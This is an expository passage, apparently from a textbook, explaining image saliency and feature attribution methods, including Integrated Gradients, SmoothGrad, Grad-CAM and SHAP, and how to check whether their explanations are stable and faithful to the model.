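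The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in brightness, which can be very different from the effect of removing an object. Erasing a tumour from a scan changes many pixels by large amounts, and the linear formula holds only close to the original image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus measured something nearer to removal by covering parts of the image with a patch and recording how the classifier's output changed. This method, called occlusion, runs the network once for each position of the patch, and someone has to choose the patch's size and colour.

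### From slopes to a coloured picture

A colour photograph has red, green and blue values for each pixel, so the backward pass returns three slopes per pixel, some of them negative. Software must then convert these slopes into one colour for each pixel of the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the choice of conversion method can greatly change the impression a map gives.

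For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute slope among the three color channels. A pixel with slopes of +0.3 for red, 0 for green and −0.3 for blue gets 0.3. If the software adds the three slopes instead, the pixel gets 0 and doesn't show up on the map.

Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so the viewer can no longer tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white on black, but in ordinary photographs it depends on the background. For example, the slopes are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps of such photographs.

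A saliency map of absolute values can hide something a clinician would want to know. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied the Integrated Gradients method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and showed positive values in green and negative ones in red. The lesions had positive edges and negative interiors, which suggested that the network responded to the boundary. Absolute values would have shown each lesion as a single bright spot.

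Scaling matters too, because a few pixels usually have much steeper slopes than the rest. Suppose one pixel has a slope of 1 and nearly all the others are below 0.05. If the software scales the map so that 1 is full brightness, nearly all the other pixels get less than 5% brightness and the picture looks black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. If that is 0.05, slopes from 0 to 0.05 fill the whole range from black to white.

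Software often rescales the brightness of each map separately, so every map has a bright spot, even when all its gradients are tiny. Two patients' maps can look equally intense although one patient's score hardly responds to any pixel. A colour bar with the actual values shows the difference. Some software also blurs the map, which merges scattered pixels into patches that look more like objects, whether or not the network treats those pixels as a unit.

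### Saturation

A slope can be zero at a pixel that matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

If a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, the slope at x = 2 is 0. The plain gradient therefore gives x no importance, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This happens because the output is saturated at x = 2, meaning that small changes in x no longer affect it.

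For example, suppose a network scores a photograph by the combined strength of two lesions, up to a maximum of 1, and each lesion has strength 1. The gradient is zero for both because a small change in either lesion leaves the score at 1. Covering one lesion also leaves the score at 1, so occlusion with a small patch misses them too. A clinician could then see a map that highlights neither lesion, even though the network relies on them entirely.

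### Multiplying the gradient by the image

One early modification of the gradient multiplies each slope by the pixel's value:

input times gradient = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input was meant to turn each pixel's sensitivity into its contribution to the score. In a linear model, the score is a sum of weights times pixel values, so each product is exactly what that pixel adds. The method does not solve saturation, because when the gradient is 0 the product is also 0, even if the pixel contributed to the score.

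The maps often look sharper than plain gradients, but Smilkov and colleagues note that some of this sharpness may come from the image itself. A black and white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none. The multiplication also makes the result depend on which colour has the value 0. If black is 0, every black pixel gets zero in the map, so the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background never highlights the ball.

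### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a reference input x′, usually a black image, and changes it gradually into the real image x. It averages each pixel's slope along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] dα

The number α runs from 0, the reference, to 1, the real image. For the network with one input, x is 2 and the reference is 0, so the input at each stage is 2α. The slope is 1 while 2α is below 1, which is the first half of the way, and 0 after that:

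IG = (2 − 0) × (∫₀^½ 1 dα + ∫_½^1 0 dα) = 2 × ½ = 1

The result equals the difference between f(2) and f(0). With two equal lesions, each gets ½. Integrated Gradients has this completeness property for the usual kinds of networks. It also gives the same values for any two networks that compute the same function, whereas DeepSHAP can give different ones.

Software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the difference in score, and to use more steps if they do not. If the software counts the slope at the kink as zero, their formula gives 0.9 for the example with 20 steps and about 0.993 with 300.

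### How a black reference hides a dark object

Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between a pixel's value and its reference value, so any pixel that matches the reference gets zero attribution. If the reference is black, this applies to every black pixel in the image.

Take an image with only two parts, a background of brightness B and an object of brightness O, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A network detects dark objects by their contrast with the background:

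score = 0.5B − 0.5O

The object is black and the background white, so the score is 0.5. Each reference below has a single brightness throughout and scores 0.

| Reference input | Credit to the white background | Credit to the black object |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| White | 0 | 0.50 |

All three rows are complete and explain the same score from the same network. With the black reference, a safety officer would see a map that highlights everything except the object that triggered the detection. A map could omit a person in dark clothes in the same way, or the dark pocket of air beside a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray.

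Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that scores near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because a carefully altered picture of a microscope can score zero for "elephant" and still leave traces of the alteration in the attributions. They consider a black image or random noise suitable, and say that black may show edges more cleanly. But all three references in the example above meet both conditions, so the conditions don't determine which one to use.

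Sarpong and Commey describe several alternatives. One is the average training image, which is a nearly uniform grey for large photograph collections and so hides grey objects instead of black ones. Expected Gradients draws many references from the training data and averages the results, much as SHAP does with its background data. A blurred copy of the image can also serve as the reference, in which case the map explains fine detail.

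Anyone recording the reference should give its actual colour, because "zero" can be ambiguous. Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, subtracted the average image from their data before training, so an input of all zeros to such a network is the average image, and black has negative values.

### Averaging away the noise

Plain gradient maps often look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates with changes to the image that are too small to matter. They gradually changed a photograph, along a straight line in pixel space, into a second image that people could not tell from the first. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the gradient values for a single pixel changed considerably.

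Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes a map, and repeats this n times before taking the average:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

M is the map for one noisy copy. SmoothGrad also requires choosing how much noise to add and how many copies to use. Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the image's brightness range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye because no one had a correct map to compare them with. They acknowledged that the scattered dots might accurately reflect how the network works, in which case smoothing would remove real information.

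The map also depends on whether the average keeps the slopes' signs. Sarpong and Commey show that an average of signed slopes is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score is the average score over noisy copies of the image. An average of absolute slopes is not the gradient of any smoothed model. If a pixel's slope is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the rest, the signed average is 0 and the pixel stays dark, while the absolute average is 1 and the pixel is highlighted.

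Noise can also push pixels outside the range of real images. For example, half the noisy copies of a fully white pixel are brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range values, and reports a proportion as high as 12.6%. SmoothGrad also doesn't fix saturation. In the example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never brings the input below 1, so the average slope stays near zero.

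Training also affects how noisy the map is. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary networks with networks trained to withstand small image changes designed to cause errors. The maps from the second group highlighted fewer pixels, but accuracy on one set of photographs fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, a loss few hospitals would accept for a clearer explanation.

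### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation produces some of the sharpest maps by changing how gradients pass backward through ReLUs, common units in image networks that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU passes the gradient on only if its input was positive. Deconvolution, an older method, passes it on only if the gradient itself is positive. Guided backpropagation passes it on only if both the input and the gradient are positive.

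Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the rule in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to see what activated particular units, because deconvolution gave no sharp, recognisable pictures for the higher layers of their network. They stated that the result is not a true gradient.

Guided backpropagation is a poor choice for justifying a decision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that it cannot identify negative influences. Suppose a network computes max(0, a) − max(0, b), with a and b both equal to 1. The true slopes are 1 and −1, but guided backpropagation gives 1 and 0. If b stands for a sign that the patient is healthy, the map omits it. Smilkov and colleagues also found that the method tends to fail on images with uniform backgrounds, and Sarpong and Commey report that its maps look much the same when the network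 has random weights.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) addressed a different problem with saliency maps. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave detailed but nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog", so they did not show which part of the picture supported which class.

Grad-CAM works inside the network. Convolutional networks, long the standard kind for images, pass small filters over the picture and produce grids of numbers called feature maps, each of which records where a certain pattern occurs. The later layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still preserve their rough position. Grad-CAM usually takes the last of these layers and computes

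αₖ = average over all cells of ∂S/∂Aₖ

map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

where Aₖ is feature map k. Each feature map gets one weight, its average slope. The method adds up the weighted feature maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

The user of Grad-CAM has to choose a layer, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers separated classes less well. The last feature maps in their networks had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The smooth outline of a Grad-CAM patch comes from enlarging this coarse map to the size of the image and does not trace the edge of a tumour.

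Setting negative totals to zero removes regions that counted against the class. Averaging the slopes can also give a cell the wrong sign. If a feature map has two cells with values 2 and 1 and slopes 0.4 and −0.2, the average slope is 0.1, so Grad-CAM gives the cells 0.2 and 0.1, and the second appears to support the class. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own slope, which gives 0.8 and −0.2. Sarpong and Commey describe HiResCAM as a correction of a known failure.

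Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map. This restores fine detail within the highlighted region, but that detail has all the faults of guided backpropagation.

### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Integrated Gradients comes from the same branch of economics as SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues equate it with the Aumann–Shapley method, which divides a cost among participants whose demands can vary continuously. Shapley's formula changes features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in every order, whereas Integrated Gradients changes them all together.

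Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same result for an additive model when they use the same reference. If the compressor's formula also accepts values between 0 and 1, and the healthy machine is the reference, both methods give 0.2 to the vibration alarm and 0.3 to the temperature alarm. The methods can differ when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues use a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a reference of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients increases both inputs together in proportion, so the first stays smaller and gets all the credit. Shapley's formula switches the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only at the second switch, so each input gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

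The paper that introduced Integrated Gradients also offered a proof that the method is the only one of its type that treats symmetric features equally. Others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four sets of conditions that single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. As with SHAP, such proofs don't determine which reference input to use.

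A more practical reason to use gradients for images is that SHAP values require so much computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features even in black and white, so a single random order for SHAP takes about 10,000 runs of the network, and one order gives only a very rough estimate. Sundararajan and colleagues add that some of the mixed images may be very different from anything in the training data.

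SHAP software usually treats groups of neighbouring pixels as the features. With 64 regions, adding them one at a time in a random order takes 65 runs of the model, but there are too many combinations of regions to test them all, so the software still has to sample them. The user must choose how to divide the image and what to put in place of a missing region, such as black, grey or a blur. A region that contains both a lesion and healthy tissue gets a single value, so the map cannot show which of the two mattered.

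### Object detectors

A classifier outputs one score per class, but an object detector in a car outputs a box, a class and a score for each object it finds. Before computing a gradient, someone must therefore pick a box and decide whether to explain its class score, position or size.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written with an AI model, describes the usual last step. The software keeps the highest-scoring box, discards others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. In a small demonstration with two faces, 60 boxes passed the threshold and two were kept. The gradient of a kept box's score does not reflect this selection, although a slightly different image might have led the software to keep another box.

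A missed pedestrian is harder to explain, because the detector's final output has no box for that pedestrian. An investigator has to recover the scores from before the threshold was applied and choose a discarded box near the pedestrian. Grad-CAM can compute a saliency map for any of these scores, but it gives each feature map one weight for the whole image. The saliency map for one pedestrian's box may therefore also highlight another pedestrian across the road.

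### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and pass information between them through attention. For example, a network with 14 × 14 pixel patches splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 patches. Gradients with respect to pixels are computed as before. Grad-CAM requires choosing a layer and arranging its patch values back into a grid.

Attention weights set how much each patch draws on the others. Sarpong and Commey warn that different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, so the weights may not explain it. They describe attention rollout, which multiplies the weights across layers to follow information through the network. Its formula contains no class score, so it gives the same map for every class. Relevance propagation instead starts from one class's score and distributes it backwards through the attention and the other parts of the network.

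Some recent work avoids gradients. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that gradients are unreliable for models that answer questions about pictures, because the answer depends on how the image and the text interact. Its method, TRACE, divides the picture into regions (64 in the classification tests) and looks for a small set that supports the output. Adding the best remaining region one at a time would take 2,080 model runs for 64 regions. TRACE instead samples sets of a fixed size, keeps those with the highest scores, and draws the next sets mostly from the regions in those it kept.

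They tested TRACE on two models that had given wrong answers about pictures. A single change to the image, based on the regions TRACE found, corrected 94% of one model's errors and 96% of the other's. This is direct evidence that the regions affected the answer, which a heat map alone does not provide. The method depends on a reference image to fill the hidden regions, and it returns only the best set of regions among those it tried. Gu and colleagues note that others extended region search to object-level models in 2025.

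### Choosing a method

Integrated Gradients is a reasonable choice for small lesions on a retinal photograph if the analyst uses both a black and a white reference, since a lesion can be darker or brighter than the tissue around it. Grad-CAM is better for checking roughly which part of a picture supported one class over another. In addition to the choices in the table, the analyst chooses which output to explain and the display settings.

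| Method | What the user must choose | Typical cost | Resolution | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Nothing more | 1 backward pass | Pixel | No |
| Input times gradient | Which colour counts as 0 | 1 backward pass | Pixel | Only for linear models |
| Integrated Gradients | Reference input, number of steps | 20–300 backward passes | Pixel | Yes, apart from rounding in the sum |
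| SmoothGrad | Amount of noise, number of copies, signed or absolute slopes | About 50 backward passes | Pixel | No |
| Guided backpropagation | Nothing more, but it alters the gradient | 1 backward pass | Pixel | No |
| Grad-CAM | Layer | 1 partial backward pass | Cells of the layer, such as 14 by 14 | No |
| SHAP on 64 regions | Regions, what fills a missing region, number of samples | 65 runs for each random order | Region | Yes |

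## Checking that the explanation repeats

SHAP software usually picks its background cases and coalitions at random, SmoothGrad adds random noise, and most training procedures involve random choices. A second run can therefore give a different explanation of the same shutdown. An explanation is stable if it stays the same when someone reruns the method, retrains the model or changes the input slightly. The first three checks below test stability, and the fourth compares explanation methods.

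| Check | Vary | Hold fixed | Measure | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun the explainer | The seed that picks background rows and coalitions | Model, case, settings | Leading feature, top three and signs over at least five runs | A feature given as a reason drops out of the top three in some runs |
| 2. Retrain the model | The training seed and the sample of training rows | Model type and settings, case, background data | Order of features that track each other | Two of them swap places in more than 10% of the models |
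| 3. Change the input slightly | Noise no larger than the sensor's or camera's own | Model, method, display settings | Overlap of the highlighted regions, together with the score | The highlighted region moves while the score barely changes |
| 4. Compare methods | The explanation method | Model, case, output explained, reference | Top features, order and signs | Methods that should agree in theory do not, or the leading feature changes sign |

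A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. Fixing the seed gives the same list every time, but only because the software repeats the same random draws.

### Rerunning the explainer

Even the compressor's explanation can fail the first check. Its SHAP values of 0.18 for the vibration alarm (V) and 0.15 for the temperature alarm (T) come from averaging over the whole fleet. If the software instead samples 100 machines and the temperature alarm is on in only 38 of them, T's value becomes 0.3 × (1 − 0.38) = 0.186, which will usually exceed V's. If the alarms are independent, T has the larger value in about 3% of samples of 100 machines and about 24% of samples of ten.

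Hwang and colleagues measured how often real explanations change in this way. They used separate seeds for training the model and choosing the background rows, and varied one while holding the other fixed. They tested five kinds of model on four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). For each test case, they ran KernelSHAP with 100 background rows, once for each of five background seeds, then compared all ten pairs of runs.

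They measured disagreement in three ways. The first was the ordinary distance between two lists of SHAP values, the square root of the summed squared differences. The second looked only at the top three features:

top-3 distance = 1 − (features in both top threes) / (features in either)

Two runs that share two of their top three features have four distinct features between them, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The third measure compared the full rankings and gave the most weight to the top ranks. Hwang and colleagues set a threshold for each measure by simulating random explanations. For the top three features, the threshold was so low that replacing even one feature exceeded it.

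The explanations looked stable by the first measure, with almost no pair of runs above the threshold, but the top three features were less stable. For a neural network called FT-Transformer, they changed in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. Many features had small values close to one another, so a tiny change could reorder them. Even the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, compared with 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes.

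A model gave one German Credit applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. No feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs. This was an extreme case, as the median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four runs.

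That applicant's explanation varied despite the high score, and this can happen with other confident predictions. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (0.4 to 0.6). Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions varied more for several kinds of model. An officer shouldn't skip the check because a prediction is confident.

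On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, while on the two large ones it generally changed them less. The experiment could not fully separate the effect of the background rows from that of the coalitions, because the software ignored the seed for sampling coalitions.

### Retraining the model

If the compressor had a second temperature sensor, so that sensors A and B almost always agreed, training might produce either 0.2 + 0.2V + 0.3A or 0.2 + 0.2V + 0.3B. The two models would give nearly the same scores and pass the same accuracy tests. If half the fleet runs hot and both sensors read hot on this machine, the marginal method correctly gives A 0.15 and B 0 for the first model, and the reverse for the second.

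Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this into a theorem. It concerns collinear features, meaning features that closely track each other, and says that no ranking of them can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
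- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with completeness in SHAP, where the values add up to a total.)

The proof is short. Suppose training can produce one model that gives A more importance than B and another that gives B more importance than A. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say A above B. A stable ranking must then put A above B for the second model too. But a faithful ranking must put B above A for that model, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

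The theorem depends on training producing both kinds of model, so the paper surveyed 77 public datasets to see how often it does. For each dataset, 20 boosted-tree models were trained and compared on pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68%), there was at least one such pair that more than 10% of the models ranked in the opposite order from the majority. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The paper's introduction describes the 68% as cases where the most important feature changes, but the survey didn't measure that, and an unstable pair could be two features of low importance.

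High correlation between two features does not by itself make their importance ranking unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between models. Mean area and mean number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped in only 2%, because one was clearly more important than the other. In a set of Lending Club loans, three groups of correlated features produced no unstable pairs.

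Changing the seed may also have no effect. The boosted-tree software that Caraker and colleagues used produces the same model whatever the seed if it trains on all rows and columns. An engineer then has to vary the training rows too, or the check will pass without testing whether the explanation repeats.

The theorem is about global rankings, which order features by their average absolute SHAP value over many cases, but a safety officer has a local explanation of one shutdown. Caraker and colleagues argue that local rankings are on average at least as unstable, since averaging over cases removes some of the variation. This assumes that averaging leaves the gap between two features unchanged, but the gap may be much wider in a particular case. The short proof carries over to a single machine if two retrained models order its features differently, but someone has to retrain the model to find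 out whether they do.

A simulation used 10,000 loan applications, with five correlated kinds of income such as salary and bonus, and 25 retrained models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants turned down, the main reason for the rejection changed depending on which model was used.

An explanation of this morning's shutdown can still be correct if it fails this check. The plant runs one frozen model, and if that model uses sensor A, an explanation that names A is correct. The failure matters when someone uses the explanation to decide which sensor is worth maintaining, or expects the same reasons after the next update.

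### Changing the input slightly

Two nearly identical photographs should get nearly identical saliency maps. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) requires a valid explanation to stay roughly constant for inputs close to the one it explains. Gradients often fail this condition because image networks built from ReLUs are made of many linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece but can jump at the border with the next, even though the score changes continuously.

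For example, a network might score a retina by the stronger of its two lesions, with strengths 0.50 and 0.49. The gradient is 1 for the first lesion and 0 for the second. If the second lesion strengthens by 0.02, the score rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, but the gradients swap and the map highlights only the second lesion. Integrated Gradients also shifts all the credit to the second lesion if the reference has no lesions, because the stronger lesion stays stronger all along the path. Shapley's formula gives 0.255 and 0.245 before the change and 0.25 and 0.26 after it. The order still flips, but a reader who sees the values can tell that the two lesions count about equally.

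In an early measurement, reported in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly moved each pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels. The predicted class stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000, both for plain gradients and for Integrated Gradients. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so the result is mainly evidence against interpreting individual pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues add that the gradient is correct for both the original and the altered photograph, and that the network's sensitivity changes between them. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, and a map that passes this check with random noise may still be vulnerable to that.

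*An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) summarises a simpler test from Kindermans and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that adding the same amount to every input should not alter a saliency map. If a model returns 2x and x is 1, the gradient and input times gradient are both 2. If x is instead recorded on a scale that starts at 10, the input becomes 11, and the model must subtract 10 first to return the same output. The gradient is still 2, but input times gradient is now 22. Integrated Gradients also gives 22 if its reference stays at zero, but gives 2 if the reference is moved to 10. Two hospitals that store brightness on different scales could therefore get different maps from equivalent networks.

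More recent work tries to make the network smoother. For a simple model that applies a smooth curve to a weighted sum of the inputs, Bhusal and colleagues prove that

change in the gradient map ≤ C × ‖w‖² × change in the input

where C is the greatest curvature of that curve and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights. Networks trained to withstand small harmful changes did give steadier maps under random noise. But another problem got worse: their maps could change a lot when the output scores hardly moved. Blurring the patterns inside the network during training reduced this, though on all three image collections it remained slightly worse than for ordinary networks. Such training already costs accuracy, and on one collection the blurring took off about four more percentage points, leaving 66.6%.

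To run the check on a scan, an engineer can make copies with added noise about as strong as the scanner's own and keep those whose score hardly changes, since the map probably should change if the score does. A clinician can then see whether the maps still highlight the same structure. The compressor's two alarms are either on or off, so they can't be changed slightly, but an engineer could run the same test on the temperature and vibration readings behind them.

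### Comparing methods

Two correct explanations of the compressor's shutdown can disagree because the two methods measure different things. The plain gradient ranks T (0.3) above V (0.2), while SHAP with the fleet as background ranks V first.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked how often explanation methods disagree in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists were bothered when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them different signs. All but one thought the values themselves could not be compared across methods.

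The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs. Four used gradients, one was KernelSHAP, and the sixth was LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs around one case. For a neural network that rated criminal defendants on seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a rank correlation below zero) for multiple defendants. For news text, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

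Some of the measures can overstate how much the methods agree. One is the share of top features that two methods have in common, which for the defendants was based on the top five of seven features. Any two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three, so the lowest possible score is 0.6.

For images, agreement between methods depended on whether the features were regions or pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which used whole regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which used pixels. For tables, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. That makes sense, since only the second pair multiplies gradients by the inputs.

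Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Neely and others had earlier found similar disagreement using another rank measure. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces part of the disagreement to the choice of reference input.

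Sarpong and Commey conclude that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, because each rests on different assumptions. An officer learns very little from a vote among six methods that measure different things. Comparing methods is more useful once their assumptions match. KernelSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP should agree when they use the same background and output scale, so a large gap points to a bug or too few samples. A gap between Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the same reference can mean that features interact.

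*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adjusting the amount of disagreement between explanations during training. This may make the model easier to explain, but when two explanations agree because the model was trained to make them agree, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Larger samples, exact values, averages and intervals

When a rerun fails, the obvious remedy is a larger background sample. On Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues raised the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600, and the share of comparisons with a changed top three fell from 49% to 19%. Averaging several runs has much the same effect, because the average of five runs with separate samples of 100 rows gives the values for all 500 rows together. On German Credit, about 9–13% of comparisons still changed with three of the sampling methods when all 790 training rows were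 used, because the software was also sampling coalitions.

TreeSHAP can remove that second source of randomness for tree models, because it gives the same values every time if the background is fixed. But Caraker and colleagues used TreeSHAP in their breast cancer test and still found the 48% rate of swaps after retraining. Exact values describe one model more precisely, but they don't show whether the explanation will stay the same when the model is retrained.

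To handle variation from retraining, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the absolute SHAP values from about 25 models. Interchangeable features then get similar averages, and the analyst reports two features as tied if their averages differ by less than 1.96 × σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference across models and M is the number of models. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduced the rate at which features swapped places from 18.7% to 3.7%.

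Some pairs need many more models. To keep swaps below 5%, the formula is

M ≥ 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true average gap. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, Δ is about 0.15 times σ, which calls for about 120 models. With 25 models this pair still swapped in 29.8% of comparisons. The reported rate with 50 models was zero, but the experiment had trained only 50 models in total, so there may have been nothing left to vary. The average also describes what this kind of training tends to produce. It can show that A and B are interchangeable in the data, but it cannot tell the officer which of the two sensors the installed model read this morning.

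A more modest remedy is for the software to report a range for each feature and not rank features whose ranges overlap. In the same artificial data, this kept swaps to between 0.2% and 3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs. For the German Credit applicant, the attribution for credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088 over five runs, and its rank ranged from first to sixth. These ranges are far more informative than the median of 0.042. But a range computed by rerunning one model covers only sampling error.

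SHAP values can also vary little between runs and still be wrong, as can happen when cluster centres serve as the background. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons when the background was cluster centres, and in 6% when it was randomly chosen rows.

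## Checking that the explanation follows the model

An edge detector, a short program that marks where brightness changes sharply in an image, would pass all the stability checks without ever running the model. Its picture stays the same when someone reruns it or retrains the model, and slight noise in the image changes it very little. However, the picture cannot be faithful to the model, because it does not depend on anything the model computes.

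An explanation that doesn't follow the model can still look convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps for a well-known image classifier with an edge detector's output, and some of the maps closely resembled it. Tumours and pedestrians have edges too, so a map that outlines a tumour may reflect what the network computed or may just trace edges in the image, and nobody can tell which by looking at it. The tests below can help, and are listed roughly from least to most effort.

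### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and computed a new saliency map for the same image at each stage. They also tried randomising each layer on its own, leaving the others trained. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, so the map should change a great deal.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. A hospital using either of the latter two methods could have shown a doctor much the same map for an untrained network.

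Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the order of the pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the signs counted as well, the correlation between the old and new orders fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A linear model with three pixels and a black reference shows how this can happen:

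| Brightness | Trained weight | Attribution | Random weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.08 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.4 | −0.40 |

If signs are ignored, the pixels rank in the same order in both columns of attributions, because the bright pixel has the largest attribution whatever its weight. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect and finds that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

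In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps don't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, which a viewer could easily accept as a sensible explanation.

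SHAP values pass the weight test almost automatically, because the software calculates them from the model's outputs. If the compressor's coefficients became −0.1 for the vibration alarm (V) and 0.4 for the temperature alarm (T), the SHAP values against the fleet would change from 0.18 to −0.09 for V and from 0.15 to 0.20 for T. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports an extreme case with images, in which the output of a fully randomised network no longer depended on the image regions, and KernelSHAP correctly gave every region the same value.

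A map that looks like an edge drawing can still pass a check that it changes when the network's weights are randomised. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that produces such maps, and compares the maps for a trained network and a fully randomised one on 100 photographs. Only about 4% of the area highlighted in either map was highlighted in both.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

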